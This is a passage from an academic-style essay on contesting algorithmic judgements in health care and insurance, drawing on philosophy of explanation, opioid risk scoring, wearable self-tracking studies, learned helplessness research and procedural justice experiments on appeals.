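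That small piece of evidence was enough for the Behms, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have understood its significance. They would also have needed to know why the employers thought the test was relevant. Ruth likewise needs to know her insurer's reasons. If it tells her only that she exceeded 20 sessions, she can check the count, but if it also explains that it chose the limit because most people with panic attacks improve sooner, she can reply that, unlike most of them, she has just had a second operation.

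Critics doubt that institutions can provide such reasons, or that people could use them. Taylor (2024) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that opaque systems often cannot supply the reasons people want, and proposes focusing on outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote describe Grote and Paulo's objection that most lay people lack the statistical literacy and specialist knowledge needed to interpret an explanation of an algorithm.

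Vredenburgh recognises that a simple explanation is cheap but may be too crude to use, while a detailed one is expensive and may make sense only to experts. She proposes that institutions state the general rules and the main reasons for them, and that experts help people apply these to their own cases free of charge. She illustrates the need with an Indiana scheme that automated welfare decisions. People received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which form or signature was missing. On cost, she notes that American lenders already have to give their principal reasons for refusing credit.

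The critics are persuasive about explanations of a model's inner workings, but contesting a judgement often requires much less. Huang and Grote deliberately ask for information rather than explanation, such as how uncertain a model is about a particular decision. Ruth's clinic could tell her in one sentence that her estimated chance of depression is 22% and that the cutoff is 17%. This would not explain how the model works, but any doctor who read it would see that the flag was weak. Judging systems by their outcomes is sensible for a regulator, but it does not help Ruth, because a system with excellent results overall can still be wrong about her.

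The hardest case is a system too complex for any simple rule to describe accurately. When such a system imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements, Vredenburgh thinks the right to explanation can rule out its use if people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. This could be a serious loss if the opaque system is the more accurate one. Ruling out a system is also harder to justify for a diagnosis than for an insurance decision, because whether someone has depression doesn't depend on whether they followed a rule.

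A right that people must invoke will also favour those who are educated and confident. Vredenburgh's free experts are meant to help with this too, by speaking for people as well as advising them. They would also see many cases, so they could notice patterns that no single patient would. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would let other people act for the affected person. They imagine a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay for a treatment because it is "non-routine". The patient can concentrate for only a few hours a day, so family and friends should be able to challenge that label.

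Such help costs money, and without it the objection is largely right, because a right to contest would mostly correct mistakes about people who were already good at dealing with institutions. But abolishing the right would not help anyone else. Behm's father managed to complain even though nobody had given his son an explanation, and a confident patient will ring the clinic even if it has no complaints form.

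### Answering a judgement about oneself

Even if the insurer's software never made mistakes and didn't disrupt any of Ruth's plans, she might still feel entitled to reply. On one view, respecting people means treating them as able to understand their own lives and give reasons. Judging someone without letting her answer fails to do that, so people should be able to answer judgements about themselves.

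Venkatasubramanian and Alfano base a version of this argument on dignity. They cite Kant and later philosophers such as Joseph Raz, who thought that respecting people's dignity involves treating them as capable of planning their future. Their version therefore also depends on planning, and it adds little when no plans are affected. The broader version would still apply if the clinic's software labelled Ruth depressed and nobody acted on the label.

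But software may not be able to disrespect anyone. Nobody takes offence at a thermometer reading, even though the patient has no chance to reply to it. Respect is owed between people, so Ruth's complaint has to be about the people who chose what the software would display. Her complaint is stronger when the claim is more personal. A company that displays her heart rate is passing on a measurement, but one that displays "high stress" while she is enjoying herself appears to be making a claim about her mind without asking her.

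If a stranger at the play had told Ruth she was stressed and walked off before she could answer, she would have found it rude but probably forgotten it by the interval. Her complaint against the watchmaker seems about as serious. The company ought to give her a way to disagree, and it does her a minor wrong if it doesn't. An insurer that ends her therapy without hearing her does something much worse, because it uses its judgement to take away something she needs.

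An institution that invites Ruth to reply should be willing to change the result if her reply is good enough. Respect does not require it to give her the result she wants, just as a judge has to listen to a defendant but need not believe her. But if the judge has signed the verdict before the hearing, listening is a pretence, and it may be more insulting than openly refusing to listen.

### When a score makes a patient less believable

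Doctors have to decide whom to believe, especially about pain, which often has no visible cause. In the United States, a risk score can affect that decision. State databases record prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and Bamboo Health's NarxCare software uses those records to score each patient's risk. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 states have integrated NarxCare into their databases.

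Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes how a woman named Kathryn went to hospital in July 2020. The hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, and a staff member remarked on her high risk scores. Pharmacies turned her away too. Kathryn knew she had never misused opioids, but saying so did not help. According to Wired, her scores were probably high because a database listed medication prescribed for her dogs under her name.

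Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that Kathryn suffered a wrong beyond the loss of treatment. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credibility than it deserves. Pozzi thinks that risk scores can have this effect. Applied to contesting, her argument is:

1. Patients' reports deserve as much credibility as the evidence warrants.
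2. Some doctors treat a high risk score as a sign that a patient is untrustworthy, and so believe her less than the evidence warrants.
3. Disbelieving someone without good reason wrongs her, even if no further harm follows.
4. So patients need a way to challenge the score and have their own account considered.

Pozzi accepts that doctors may have good reasons to distrust a particular patient, but she is concerned about bad ones. She cites a study in which clinicians reported refusing to prescribe for new patients with worrying database profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. That excludes many people with chronic pain, who have little evidence beyond their own word. If one prejudiced doctor disbelieves a patient, another may correct the mistake, but a score follows her from doctor to doctor, and doctors who fear legal action for overprescribing are less free to ignore it.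 Pozzi calls the result a "contestability vacuum".

In a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), she argues that the scores also cause hermeneutical injustice. This is Fricker's term for the wrong done to people who have too little part in shaping the concepts that others use to understand their experience. For example, NarxCare's inputs include the number of doctors who have prescribed for a patient. A high number may suggest that the patient is collecting drugs, but people with several illnesses also see several doctors, and they had no say in how the software would interpret that number.

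In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns replies that human doctors have almost all the same faults. Pozzi herself cites evidence that clinicians underestimate women's pain and undertreat Black patients. Burns argues that a rigorous model could reduce such injustice, because outsiders could inspect it in ways they cannot inspect a doctor's mind. But he defines a rigorous system as one that people can question at least as fully as they could question a person doing the same job, and he concedes that current opioid scores may not qualify. A score that nobody can effectively question does not meet that definition, so his reply supports contesting more than it undermines it.

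Hummel (2026) raises a more serious difficulty in *Privilege Under Review*. Testimonial injustice, as Fricker defines it, requires prejudice, and a doctor who trusts a computer too much is mistaken but not necessarily prejudiced. If a score predicted addiction much better than patients or doctors could, a doctor who gave a patient's denial less weight might be following the evidence. Hummel concludes that critics need to show that a score is inaccurate before calling its use unjust.

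He thinks they can do so for NarxCare. He cites, among other evidence, a 2021 study of one of its component scores, in which patients whom the score wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. These patients have an especially strong need for relief.

Wang and colleagues tried to check the software's accuracy by rebuilding it. In 2023, after Pozzi had criticised its secrecy, Bamboo Health published a technical description of a fairly simple statistical model whose inputs include doses and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. Wang and colleagues trained models on similar inputs, using California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims. The company reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75 of every 100 people flagged by its model have the predicted outcome. For the rebuilt models, the figure was between 1 and 32 in every 100,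 even after the researchers added social and economic data and tried more sophisticated methods.

The models' results are not directly comparable because Bamboo Health's model predicted deaths from overdose, whereas the rebuilt models predicted treatment for addiction or opioid-related diagnoses, and precision depends partly on how common an outcome is in the data. Wang and colleagues do not claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong, but their results suggest that outsiders cannot reproduce its reported accuracy from the published description, which makes the scores a poor basis for doubting a patient's honesty.

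Even an accurate score would not justify every use a doctor might make of it. A high score can be a reason for caution, but it cannot settle a dispute about whether the score is right. If Kathryn says that her score is wrong and a doctor disbelieves her because the score is high, nothing she says can count against it. The doctor has to look at other evidence, such as the list of prescriptions, where the dogs' medication might have come to light. This argument for contesting scores does not depend on anyone being prejudiced.

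### What a patient needs to know

Ploug and Holm assume that patients already have rights to privacy and to protect themselves against harm and discrimination. AI diagnosis can put all of these rights at risk. Patients can protect themselves only if they can contest the diagnosis, and they can contest it effectively only if they know enough about how it was made. So patients have a right to contest it, and the clinic has a duty to give them the information they need to do so. Ploug and Holm divide this information into four kinds, with 13 items in all.

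| Kind of information | What Ruth could ask | What she could protect herself against |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | What types of data about me did the software use, and where did they come from? | Invasions of privacy and errors in her records |
| Bias | What data did the developers train it on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias did anyone do? | Discrimination |
| Performance | How accurate is it, and how do you know? Which facts mattered most in my case? What are the alternatives, and what would make you reconsider? | A wrong diagnosis |
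| Division of labour | What did the software do, what did my doctor do, and who is responsible? | A doctor who relies too heavily on the software |

Letting patients contest is less demanding than it looks. The clinic has to tell every patient when a doctor has used advice from AI, but it has to provide the rest of the information only if a patient contests. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation. Nobody has to trace the model's calculations, so clinics can keep using complex models without losing accuracy. Most of the work is in collecting the information and training staff to explain it.

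It is less certain that the information would enable patients to protect themselves. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that it makes little sense to contest a diagnosis just because the software performs poorly, since poor performance does not show what the doctor should have considered instead. Knowing where her data came from could help Ruth discover the other patient's depressive episode, and knowing which facts mattered most could prompt her to mention her ankle. She could do much less with a description of the training data, which a regulator or patients' organisation could use better.

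Bias is particularly hard for one person to establish. Ploug and Holm suggest that a clinic could test for it in an individual case by altering some of the inputs and seeing whether the result changes. Huang and Grote show that the number of tests needed grows quickly. A model may give the same result if a tester changes only a patient's sex or only her race, but a different one if the tester changes both. A thorough test of three suspect features therefore has to cover 7 combinations, and a test of ten has to cover 1,023. A computer could run them all, but someone would still have to interpret the results, and age and sex are often legitimate reasons for a different diagnosis.

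Another possible objection to the list is that nobody asks this much of human doctors. Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether demands for transparency hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, whose reasoning is also partly hidden. Few doctors could tell Ruth how often they misdiagnose depression. Ploug and Holm agree that doctors can be biased and opaque, and reply that patients should be able to contest doctors' diagnoses too. The requirements would have to differ, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data.

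Another problem with the objection is that patients can already do a lot to contest a doctor's judgement. Ruth can ask her doctor why he suspects depression, tell him about her ankle and see whether he changes his mind, within a few minutes. If he doesn't, she can ask another doctor, who may see things differently. She can't have that conversation with the clinic's software, and another clinic may use the same software. Rules about contesting software partly restore what she already has with her doctor. Where doctors are less open, as they are about their error rates, that is a reason to expect more of them.

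Ploug and Holm describe their list as a minimum for health care, where decisions are supposed to serve the patient. They suggest that the requirements could reasonably be stronger where interests conflict, as in lending and law. Ruth's insurer has a similar conflict, because it saves money when her therapy ends. Their argument is about diagnosis, but it gives her grounds to expect more from the insurer than from the clinic.

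### Insurers, clinics and watches

Two of the arguments support a right against institutions but give little support to users of consumer products. The argument from agency applies to institutions people cannot avoid, and the argument from patients' rights applies to institutions responsible for their care. The argument from epistemic injustice also mainly supports rights against institutions, since a watch cannot doubt Ruth's honesty. It applies to the watch if a doctor or insurer uses the watch's scores to decide whether to believe her.

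The arguments from error and respect support both a right against institutions and a control in a consumer product. They support human review of the insurer's decision, rather than an override, because Ruth knows things about her recovery that the insurer doesn't, but she is not the only judge of whether more therapy is likely to help, and other people's premiums help to pay for it. They support letting her override the watch's stress reading because she is the best judge of whether she feels stressed, and any harm from a mistake would fall almost entirely on her.

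Any of the five arguments that supports a control in a product also supports a right against institutions. The case for the control is weaker than the case for the right, because Ruth can stop wearing the watch, but the control is easy to provide. If her insurer started using the watch's scores to decide how much therapy she needed, an override on the watch would no longer be enough, and she would also need a right to challenge how the insurer used them.

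## Self-doubt and helplessness when an output cannot be changed

Suppose Ruth's watch gives her no way to reject its score of 81. She might start to doubt that she enjoyed the play, become anxious about her stress, stop wearing the watch, or stop trying to correct anything software gets wrong about her. These are four different effects, and each needs its own evidence.

| Effect | What Ruth might do | What would be evidence of it |
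|---|---|---|
| She believes the output over her own sense | Decide that she must have been stressed at the play without noticing | Her account of how she felt moves towards the score |
| Her feelings change | Become tense after reading the score | Her mood changes after a score that researchers invented |
| She gives up on the product | Put the watch in a drawer | She stops wearing it or looking at it |
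| She gives up on acting | Throw away the insurer's appeal form because she expects nothing to change | She does nothing in a new situation where acting would help |

One effect can occur without the others. Ruth might be sure the score is wrong and still find it upsetting. And if she puts the watch in a drawer, she is still acting, because that stops the scores.

### Believing the output

In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion. Many respondents thought such systems would measure their emotions objectively.

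The researchers then gave 64 people feedback based on electrodermal activity, the changes in the skin's electrical properties that come with sweating. One version of the system presented the activity as a sign that the person was "alert and engaged", another as a sign that the person was "stressed", and a control version offered no interpretation.

The interpretations significantly influenced how participants judged their own emotions. Dritsa and Houben (2025), in *The Data-Expectation Gap*, summarise the result as more stress with the negative version and less with the positive one. Participants described ways of testing the system but still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

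This is good evidence that a label can change what people say they feel, but weaker evidence that it changes the feeling itself, because someone whose heart is pounding may accept either "engaged" or "stressed" as a description of the same state. The experiment also did not compare people who could correct the label with people who could not. Being able to correct it might have made little difference to those who believed the system, since they would have seen nothing to correct. If Ruth decides she must have been stressed without noticing, she will not press an override button even if her watch has one.

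Experience seems to make people less deferential to automated judgements. In *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) asked 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors to conduct a mock session, which software scored for qualities such as empathy. In interviews, the novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they considered them objective. The experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that did not match their own view of the session.

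The study's title makes the therapists sound more defeated than they were. According to Northeastern University (2018), where Hirsch was a professor, the title comes from a remark by one therapist, and all of them saw value in the tool. The software's evaluations were about 90% accurate when compared with a human expert's, so a novice still learning the skill may have been sensible to defer to it. It makes less sense for Ruth to defer to her stress score, because she has had a lifetime's practice at noticing how she feels.

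*Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues, 2026) found similar confidence among eight people aged 64 to 82 who had lived with cardiovascular disease for 4 to 24 years. In interviews after a week of keeping diaries, they gave more weight to bodily sensations than to device readings, but they did not ignore the readings. One woman who was short of breath saw that her oxygen reading was still high, and decided to sit down and relax instead of seeking help. Her decision was reasonable if the reading was right, but could have been dangerous otherwise.

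For *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2026), Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues interviewed 14 women aged 18 to 35 about apps that track menstrual cycles and predict moods and symptoms. When a prediction did not match how they felt, the women tended to question themselves, and only two expressed doubt about the prediction. One woman wondered whether she was depressed because she felt sad at a point in her cycle when her app had led her to think she should be happy.

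The app gave the same woman little opportunity to reject a mood prediction, but it let her edit the dates of past periods. She changed them until the prediction matched her mood, telling herself that some of the bleeding might have been spotting. The original dates were probably right, and the new ones could make the app's later predictions worse and would mislead a doctor who asked about her cycle.

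Her workaround is evidence that a fixed output doesn't always make people passive. It also suggests how much she wanted the app's output to match her mood, even though she already knew how she felt.

### When a false score changes how people feel

Researchers have to invent a sleep score to test whether the score itself makes people feel worse. With a real score, the bad night that lowered it could also cause the next day's tiredness.

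Gavriloff and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, gave false sleep feedback to 63 people with insomnia. They randomly assigned each person to be told that they had slept well or badly. The feedback appeared at the person's usual rising time, on a watch that imitated a consumer sleep tracker. Participants rated their symptoms just before they saw the feedback, then again at noon and 3 p.m. Those told they had slept badly reported worse daytime functioning, and more sleepiness and fatigue, than those told they had slept well. The experiment had no group without feedback, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the bad feedback and how much from the good.

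False feedback may affect performance as well as symptoms. The online magazine Massive Science describes experiments in which researchers gave people false information about their amount of REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Those told they had little REM sleep did worse on tests of attention and processing speed, whereas people's own ratings of their sleep were not associated with their results. The same article describes a 2005 study by Christina Semler and Allison Harvey, in which telling people with insomnia that they had slept badly impaired their daytime functioning.

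A pilot study by Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, found no harm from false sleep scores in self-described good sleepers. It recruited 54 people, who kept a sleep diary for two weeks. After the first week, each of them received an email with a false score, supposedly calculated from the diary. The score was either 92 out of 100, with a smiling face, or 22 out of 100, with an unhappy one. Among the people with complete data, the two groups did not differ significantly in how active their minds were before bed, how they slept or how anxious they felt. Those who received a score of 22 reported sleeping an average of 455 minutes a night in the week before it and 463 minutes in the week after.

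These results are compatible. Gavriloff and colleagues measured how people functioned on the day of the feedback, whereas Robson and colleagues measured sleep over the following week. An email is also easier to dismiss than a watch that has apparently been recording all night. The results do not establish that only people with insomnia are vulnerable, because the "good sleepers" in the pilot study averaged 9.28 on a standard questionnaire on which scores above 5 usually indicate poor sleep.

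Robson and colleagues suggest that repeated scores might do more harm than a single one, and most sleep tracker users can see a score every morning. In 2017, Baron and colleagues described patients preoccupied with perfecting their sleep data, and called the problem orthosomnia. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, the protocol for a randomised trial, suggests that trackers may feed such anxiety when they compare users with the general population.

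An accurate output can also increase anxiety. One of Dritsa and Houben's participants felt uneasy, checked her watch and found that her heart rate was slightly raised. She took this as confirmation that something was wrong. Being able to correct the reading would not have helped her, because it was probably accurate.

Predictions are harder to study than scores because they come before the feeling and may help to produce it. Several of the women Zhou and colleagues interviewed thought mood predictions affected them in this way, and one compared her app to a horoscope. Zhou and three co-authors then used such apps for eight weeks and kept journals. Three of the four noticed something soon after an app predicted it. One had headaches, another had cramps about an hour after the prediction, and the third had an energetic day.

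The researcher with headaches wondered whether the app, after seven years of her data, could now recognise what was happening in her body better than she could. The one with cramps thought the prediction had drawn her attention to a sensation she might otherwise have missed. The researchers could not tell whether a prediction had caused an experience, helped them notice it or simply been right. They had also analysed the interviews before starting their journals, so they knew what they might find.

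The effect may not depend on software. One interviewee avoided mood predictions because, when she had tracked her cycle with pen and paper, knowing where she was in it made her think she ought to feel a certain way.

Some users welcome the influence. Four of the women valued predictions that matched their bad moods, because the match reassured them that they had a reason for feeling sad or irritable. That reassurance could be harmful if the app is wrong, because a woman who puts months of misery down to her cycle may not look for another cause, such as depression or a job she hates.

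### Ignoring the score or abandoning the product

In everyday use, people often ignore wrong outputs. Dritsa and Houben gave 16 people a Fitbit to wear for three weeks, asked them about their sleep, stress and activities several times a day, and interviewed them afterwards. The records contained many more possible mismatches than the participants mentioned. Some people had missed them because they rarely or never opened the app. Fourteen of the 16 said they ignored mismatches because they trusted their own feelings.

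The same person could react differently on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 14 people were unaffected. One man calmed down when his watch showed a normal heart rate, but another time a poor sleep score spoiled his mood after what had seemed a good night. Four participants felt worse after a *good* score, mostly because they were exhausted and the score seemed to contradict this, which annoyed them but didn't convince them that they were rested.

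The participants may have been unusually sceptical. Most came from a university, several were researchers in design or data science, and all but one had used a similar device. They also had three weeks to see the watch make mistakes. The people in Hollis and colleagues' experiment probably had less opportunity to learn how far to trust the system, which may be why they deferred to it more.

Some people stop using a product. Dritsa and Houben mention a user who had bought a heart-rate monitor to manage anxiety and gave it up after hearing that it was inaccurate. They also analysed 200 product reviews and found that distrust of one measurement could lead users to distrust others. One reviewer concluded from a watch's faulty location data that its heart-rate and sleep data would be unreliable too. Others persevered. About 10% contacted customer support, and 12% found workarounds such as adjusting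 the strap or editing the data by hand.

People can also switch products. One of Zhou's co-authors has an irregular cycle, and her apps kept calling her period "late" even though she had set them to allow for irregular periods. She felt the word made her body seem faulty. She came to prefer an app that sometimes just counted the days.

Studies of current users miss most of the people who have stopped using an app. Thirteen of the 14 women Zhou and colleagues interviewed still used a tracking app, so as a group they may trust predictions more than women who have tried such apps and stopped.

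Abandoning a product ends the problem, though it is a loss if most of the product's outputs are useful. Ruth cannot avoid her insurer's decisions as easily.

### What learned helplessness is

The worry that people give up when they cannot change an output draws on the psychological theory of learned helplessness, in which passivity follows repeated exposure to events one cannot affect. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested the idea on 24 dogs in three groups of eight.

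On the first day, the dogs in two of the groups received 64 electric shocks, about 90 seconds apart, while strapped into a harness. One group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other group received shocks of matching length, but pressing the panel did nothing, and these dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The remaining group received no shocks.

A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments for ten trials. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping over a barrier into the other compartment before it started, or end it by jumping afterwards.

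| What happened in the harness | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| The dog could end the shocks | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| The dog could not end the shocks | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Dogs that had been able to end the shocks did about as well as dogs that had received none, so shocks alone could not explain the failures. A week later, the six dogs that had failed almost every time had ten more trials, and five of them failed every one.

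Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. In terms of probability, an animal has control if some action changes its chance of relief:

P(relief | action) ≠ P(relief | no action)

When dogs could not end the shocks, a shock was just as likely to stop if they did nothing as if they responded. According to the theory, they expected the same in the box and so had little reason to jump.

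Similar experiments on people used unpleasant noise and puzzles. Hiroto (1974) found that people exposed to noise they couldn't control were later worse at escaping noise they could have escaped. The effect was stronger in people who tended to see events as outside their control. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that helplessness could carry over from one kind of task to another. People who had experienced inescapable noise did worse at solving anagrams, and people who had attempted insoluble problems did worse at escaping noise. Helplessness would have to carry over in a similar way for a stress score that Ruth can't correct to affect how she deals with her insurer.

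In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation of learned helplessness. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals learn when they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the evidence, much of it from rats. A long series of shocks strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which makes the rats fearful and passive. If a rat can end the shocks by turning a wheel, its prefrontal cortex detects this and calms the brainstem cells. Activating those cells with drugs produces the same passivity without any shocks. The cells also stay oversensitive for about as long as the passivity lasts, usually two or three days. This short duration was a puzzle for the old theory, since an animal that had learned a general lesson should have remembered it for longer.

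The older explanation remains in use. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, for example, treats the lack of any connection between action and outcome as the central cause. Both explanations predict that people who can change an unpleasant output will be less passive later than people who cannot. The older one attributes this difference to futile attempts, which teach people to stop trying, and the newer one to successful attempts, which protect people from becoming passive.

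Another experiment from 1967 fits the newer theory well. Dogs that had already learned to escape shocks in the box did not become passive after inescapable shocks in the harness, but dogs whose earlier shocks in the box had also been inescapable did. If people are similar, which is a large inference from dogs, persuading the clinic to delete one wrong entry might make Ruth more persistent with her insurer.

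### Whether fixed outputs cause it

A fixed output would count as a cause of learned helplessness only if four things were true:

1. The output or its consequences are unpleasant and keep recurring.
2. Nothing the person does makes any difference to them.
3. She later fails to act in a different situation where acting would help.
4. People who receive the same outputs but can change them are less passive in that situation.

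Consumer wearables usually do not meet the second condition. Ruth cannot correct yesterday's score of 81, but she may get a lower one tomorrow by resting, and she can take the watch off, whereas the dogs could not leave the harness. An insurer that keeps refusing to pay, whatever its customers send, comes much closer to meeting the condition.

The third condition distinguishes helplessness from realism. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, describes helpless people as perceiving no control even though control might still be possible. Suppose Ruth's insurer reverses 40% of the refusals that people appeal and none of the others. If months of dealing with software she can't argue with have convinced her that appeals never work, and she throws the appeal form away, she is helpless in this sense. If the insurer rejects every appeal, she is right, and throwing the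 form away saves her the time an appeal would take.

Nolasco, Vargo and Kise (2025), in *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables*, come closest to reporting helplessness among users of a health tracker. They interviewed long-term users of the Oura ring, which monitors sleep, and noticed "a semblance of learned helplessness". The users believed school, work and their social lives prevented them from changing how they lived. Nolasco and colleagues suspect that depending on a wearable's instructions undermines people's confidence in their ability to change.

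This is weak evidence about the effects of outputs that users cannot change. The users blamed their circumstances, and Nolasco and colleagues do not report that an uncorrectable score discouraged anyone. Theirs is a position paper that does not give the number of interviewees and has no comparison group. Some users may also have been right to blame their circumstances. A student with early lectures and an evening job has limited control over her sleep, regardless of what her ring displays.

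The claim that uncorrectable outputs cause learned helplessness is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has no direct evidence behind it yet. None of these studies of health and wellbeing software randomly assigned who could correct an output and then measured helplessness. The experiments by Hollis and colleagues and by Gavriloff and colleagues varied the output itself, and their results support the claim that an output can influence people's judgements and symptoms. They do not show that being able to correct the output would have protected anyone.

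The experiment with the dogs suggests a way to test this. Researchers could pair up volunteers and show both members of each pair the same false message, such as "high stress", several times a day. One person could remove the message by pressing a button marked "wrong". The other would have an identical button that did nothing, and her message would disappear only when her partner's did, so both would see it for the same length of time. A separate group would see no messages. The next day, all the volunteers would receive an incorrect bill for their travel expenses, with a working form for disputing it. If the people whose button did nothing used the form less often than their partners did, the difference would have to come from their lack of control, because the messages were the same.

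## Whether having a say matters when the result stays the same

Suppose Ruth writes to her insurer that she still has panic attacks and has just had a second operation. A reviewer reads her letter and replies, but the insurer still stops paying for her therapy. Ruth has had a chance to state her view (voice) but no power to change the result (outcome control). She would have outcome control over her stress score if her watch let her override it, whereas an appeal gives her voice but leaves outcome control with the reviewer.

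Voice has instrumental value when it leads to a better result, for instance because Ruth's letter contains a fact that the insurer's software had no record of. Any other value it has is non-instrumental. For example, Ruth might be glad that the insurer listened to her and treated her as someone who counts, even though she lost. An appeal that never changes anything would be a waste of her time if voice had only instrumental value. Non-instrumental value would give the insurer a reason to hear her even when it is almost certainly right, but the insurer might then be tempted to offer hearings instead of better decisions.

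### Speaking before a decision, after it or not at all

Research on this question began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied mock trials. Even when they lost, people tended to think a trial was fairer if each side presented its own case than if a court-appointed investigator presented both. As Lee, Jain and colleagues explain in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Thibaut and Walker thought fairness depended on how much control people have over the process and the decision. They thought people valued control over the evidence mainly because it gave them a better chance of winning.

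The losers in such trials had spoken before the verdict, when they could still hope to win, and that hope might explain why they approved of the procedure. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether having a say still made a procedure seem fairer without that hope. They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a target to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke.

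Students who spoke after the researchers had set the target could not have valued speaking as a way to get an easier one, yet they thought the procedure fairer than students who had no say did. Having a say therefore had some value for them beyond any effect on the target. Students who spoke beforehand gave still higher ratings, which suggests that the chance to influence the target mattered too. In a further analysis, the students' sense of control explained part of the benefit of having a say, but not all of it.

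*Action or opportunity* reports a later laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought a procedure was, but actually speaking did not. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two more such experiments, in which people reacted worse to speaking after a decision than before it, but only if the leader who made the decision was very confident. A late hearing may therefore do less for Ruth if the insurer's first letter presents the refusal as beyond doubt. In *Beyond 'Voice'*, Bies describes evidence that justifying a decision also affects how fair people think it is, whether or not they had a say.

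### Appeals against algorithms

Lee and colleagues applied these ideas to algorithms in 2019. They asked 71 people, in 23 groups, to divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person entered how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm divided the items. Participants rated the fairness of the result when they first saw it, again after an explanation of how the algorithm had reached it, and again after their group had discussed it and had the chance to change it.

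Only five groups changed anything. Even so, among people who initially rated their group's result "somewhat fair" or lower, the average fairness rating rose from 3.77 out of 7 to 4.32 after the explanation and to 5.63 after the discussion. Among people who were satisfied from the start, the average was 6.36 both at the beginning and at the end.

Lee and colleagues conclude that outcome control made the results seem fairer whether or not people used it. But this is weak evidence that a say matters when it cannot change the result, because these groups could have changed theirs. Seventeen participants said that trying out alternatives had convinced them that the algorithm's division might be the best available, which is a practical benefit. Every group that discussed its result could also alter it, so the discussion itself may explain much of the effect. People who give unusually low ratings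 also tend to give higher ones the next time they are asked, whatever happens in between.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested appeals on a larger scale. They ran nine online surveys, each with between 384 and 538 Americans, who read short descriptions of decisions made by companies' software, such as which job applicants to hire and which insurance claims to pay. Respondents rated each decision's legitimacy from −100 to +100. When the result was bad for the person concerned, the average rating was −4 if the description mentioned no safeguard and 18 if it mentioned an appeal to a review board. When the result was good, an appeal made little difference (33 without and 36 with).

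The 22-point gain for bad results probably overstates the appeal's effect, because the two ratings came from different surveys. In the survey that varied both the result and the safeguard, an appeal added about 8 points compared with only telling people that a computer had made the decision. An appeal barely improved ratings of decisions made on indefensible grounds. When the software had relied partly on someone's race, the average rating was −34 without an appeal and −32 with one.

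The respondents in those surveys judged appeals separately from explanations. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) studied the two together in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They told 267 people about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected. Versions of the story differed in whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee checked cases in which the software was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the rejection. In some versions Kim could object and send new information to the original decision maker, and in others Kim could ask a different person to make a new decision.

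Both ways of contesting made the procedure seem fairer, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The effect was large by the usual conventions (partial eta squared of 0.14). The chance to contest accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. Explanations had an even larger effect (0.22) on how fair people found the information Kim received. The employee's checks had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed.

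Part of the effect of contesting comes from the way the researchers measured fairness. They averaged seven questions, one of them about whether the decision could be corrected, so a reader who only noticed the appeal would give a higher score. Judging by the separate answers, most readers doubted that an appeal would give Kim much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Kim's chance to express a view averaged −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its type. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result rose from −1.69 to −1.21 or −1.30.

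Later work broadly supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a chance to challenge a result makes a process seem fairer. But Yurrita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

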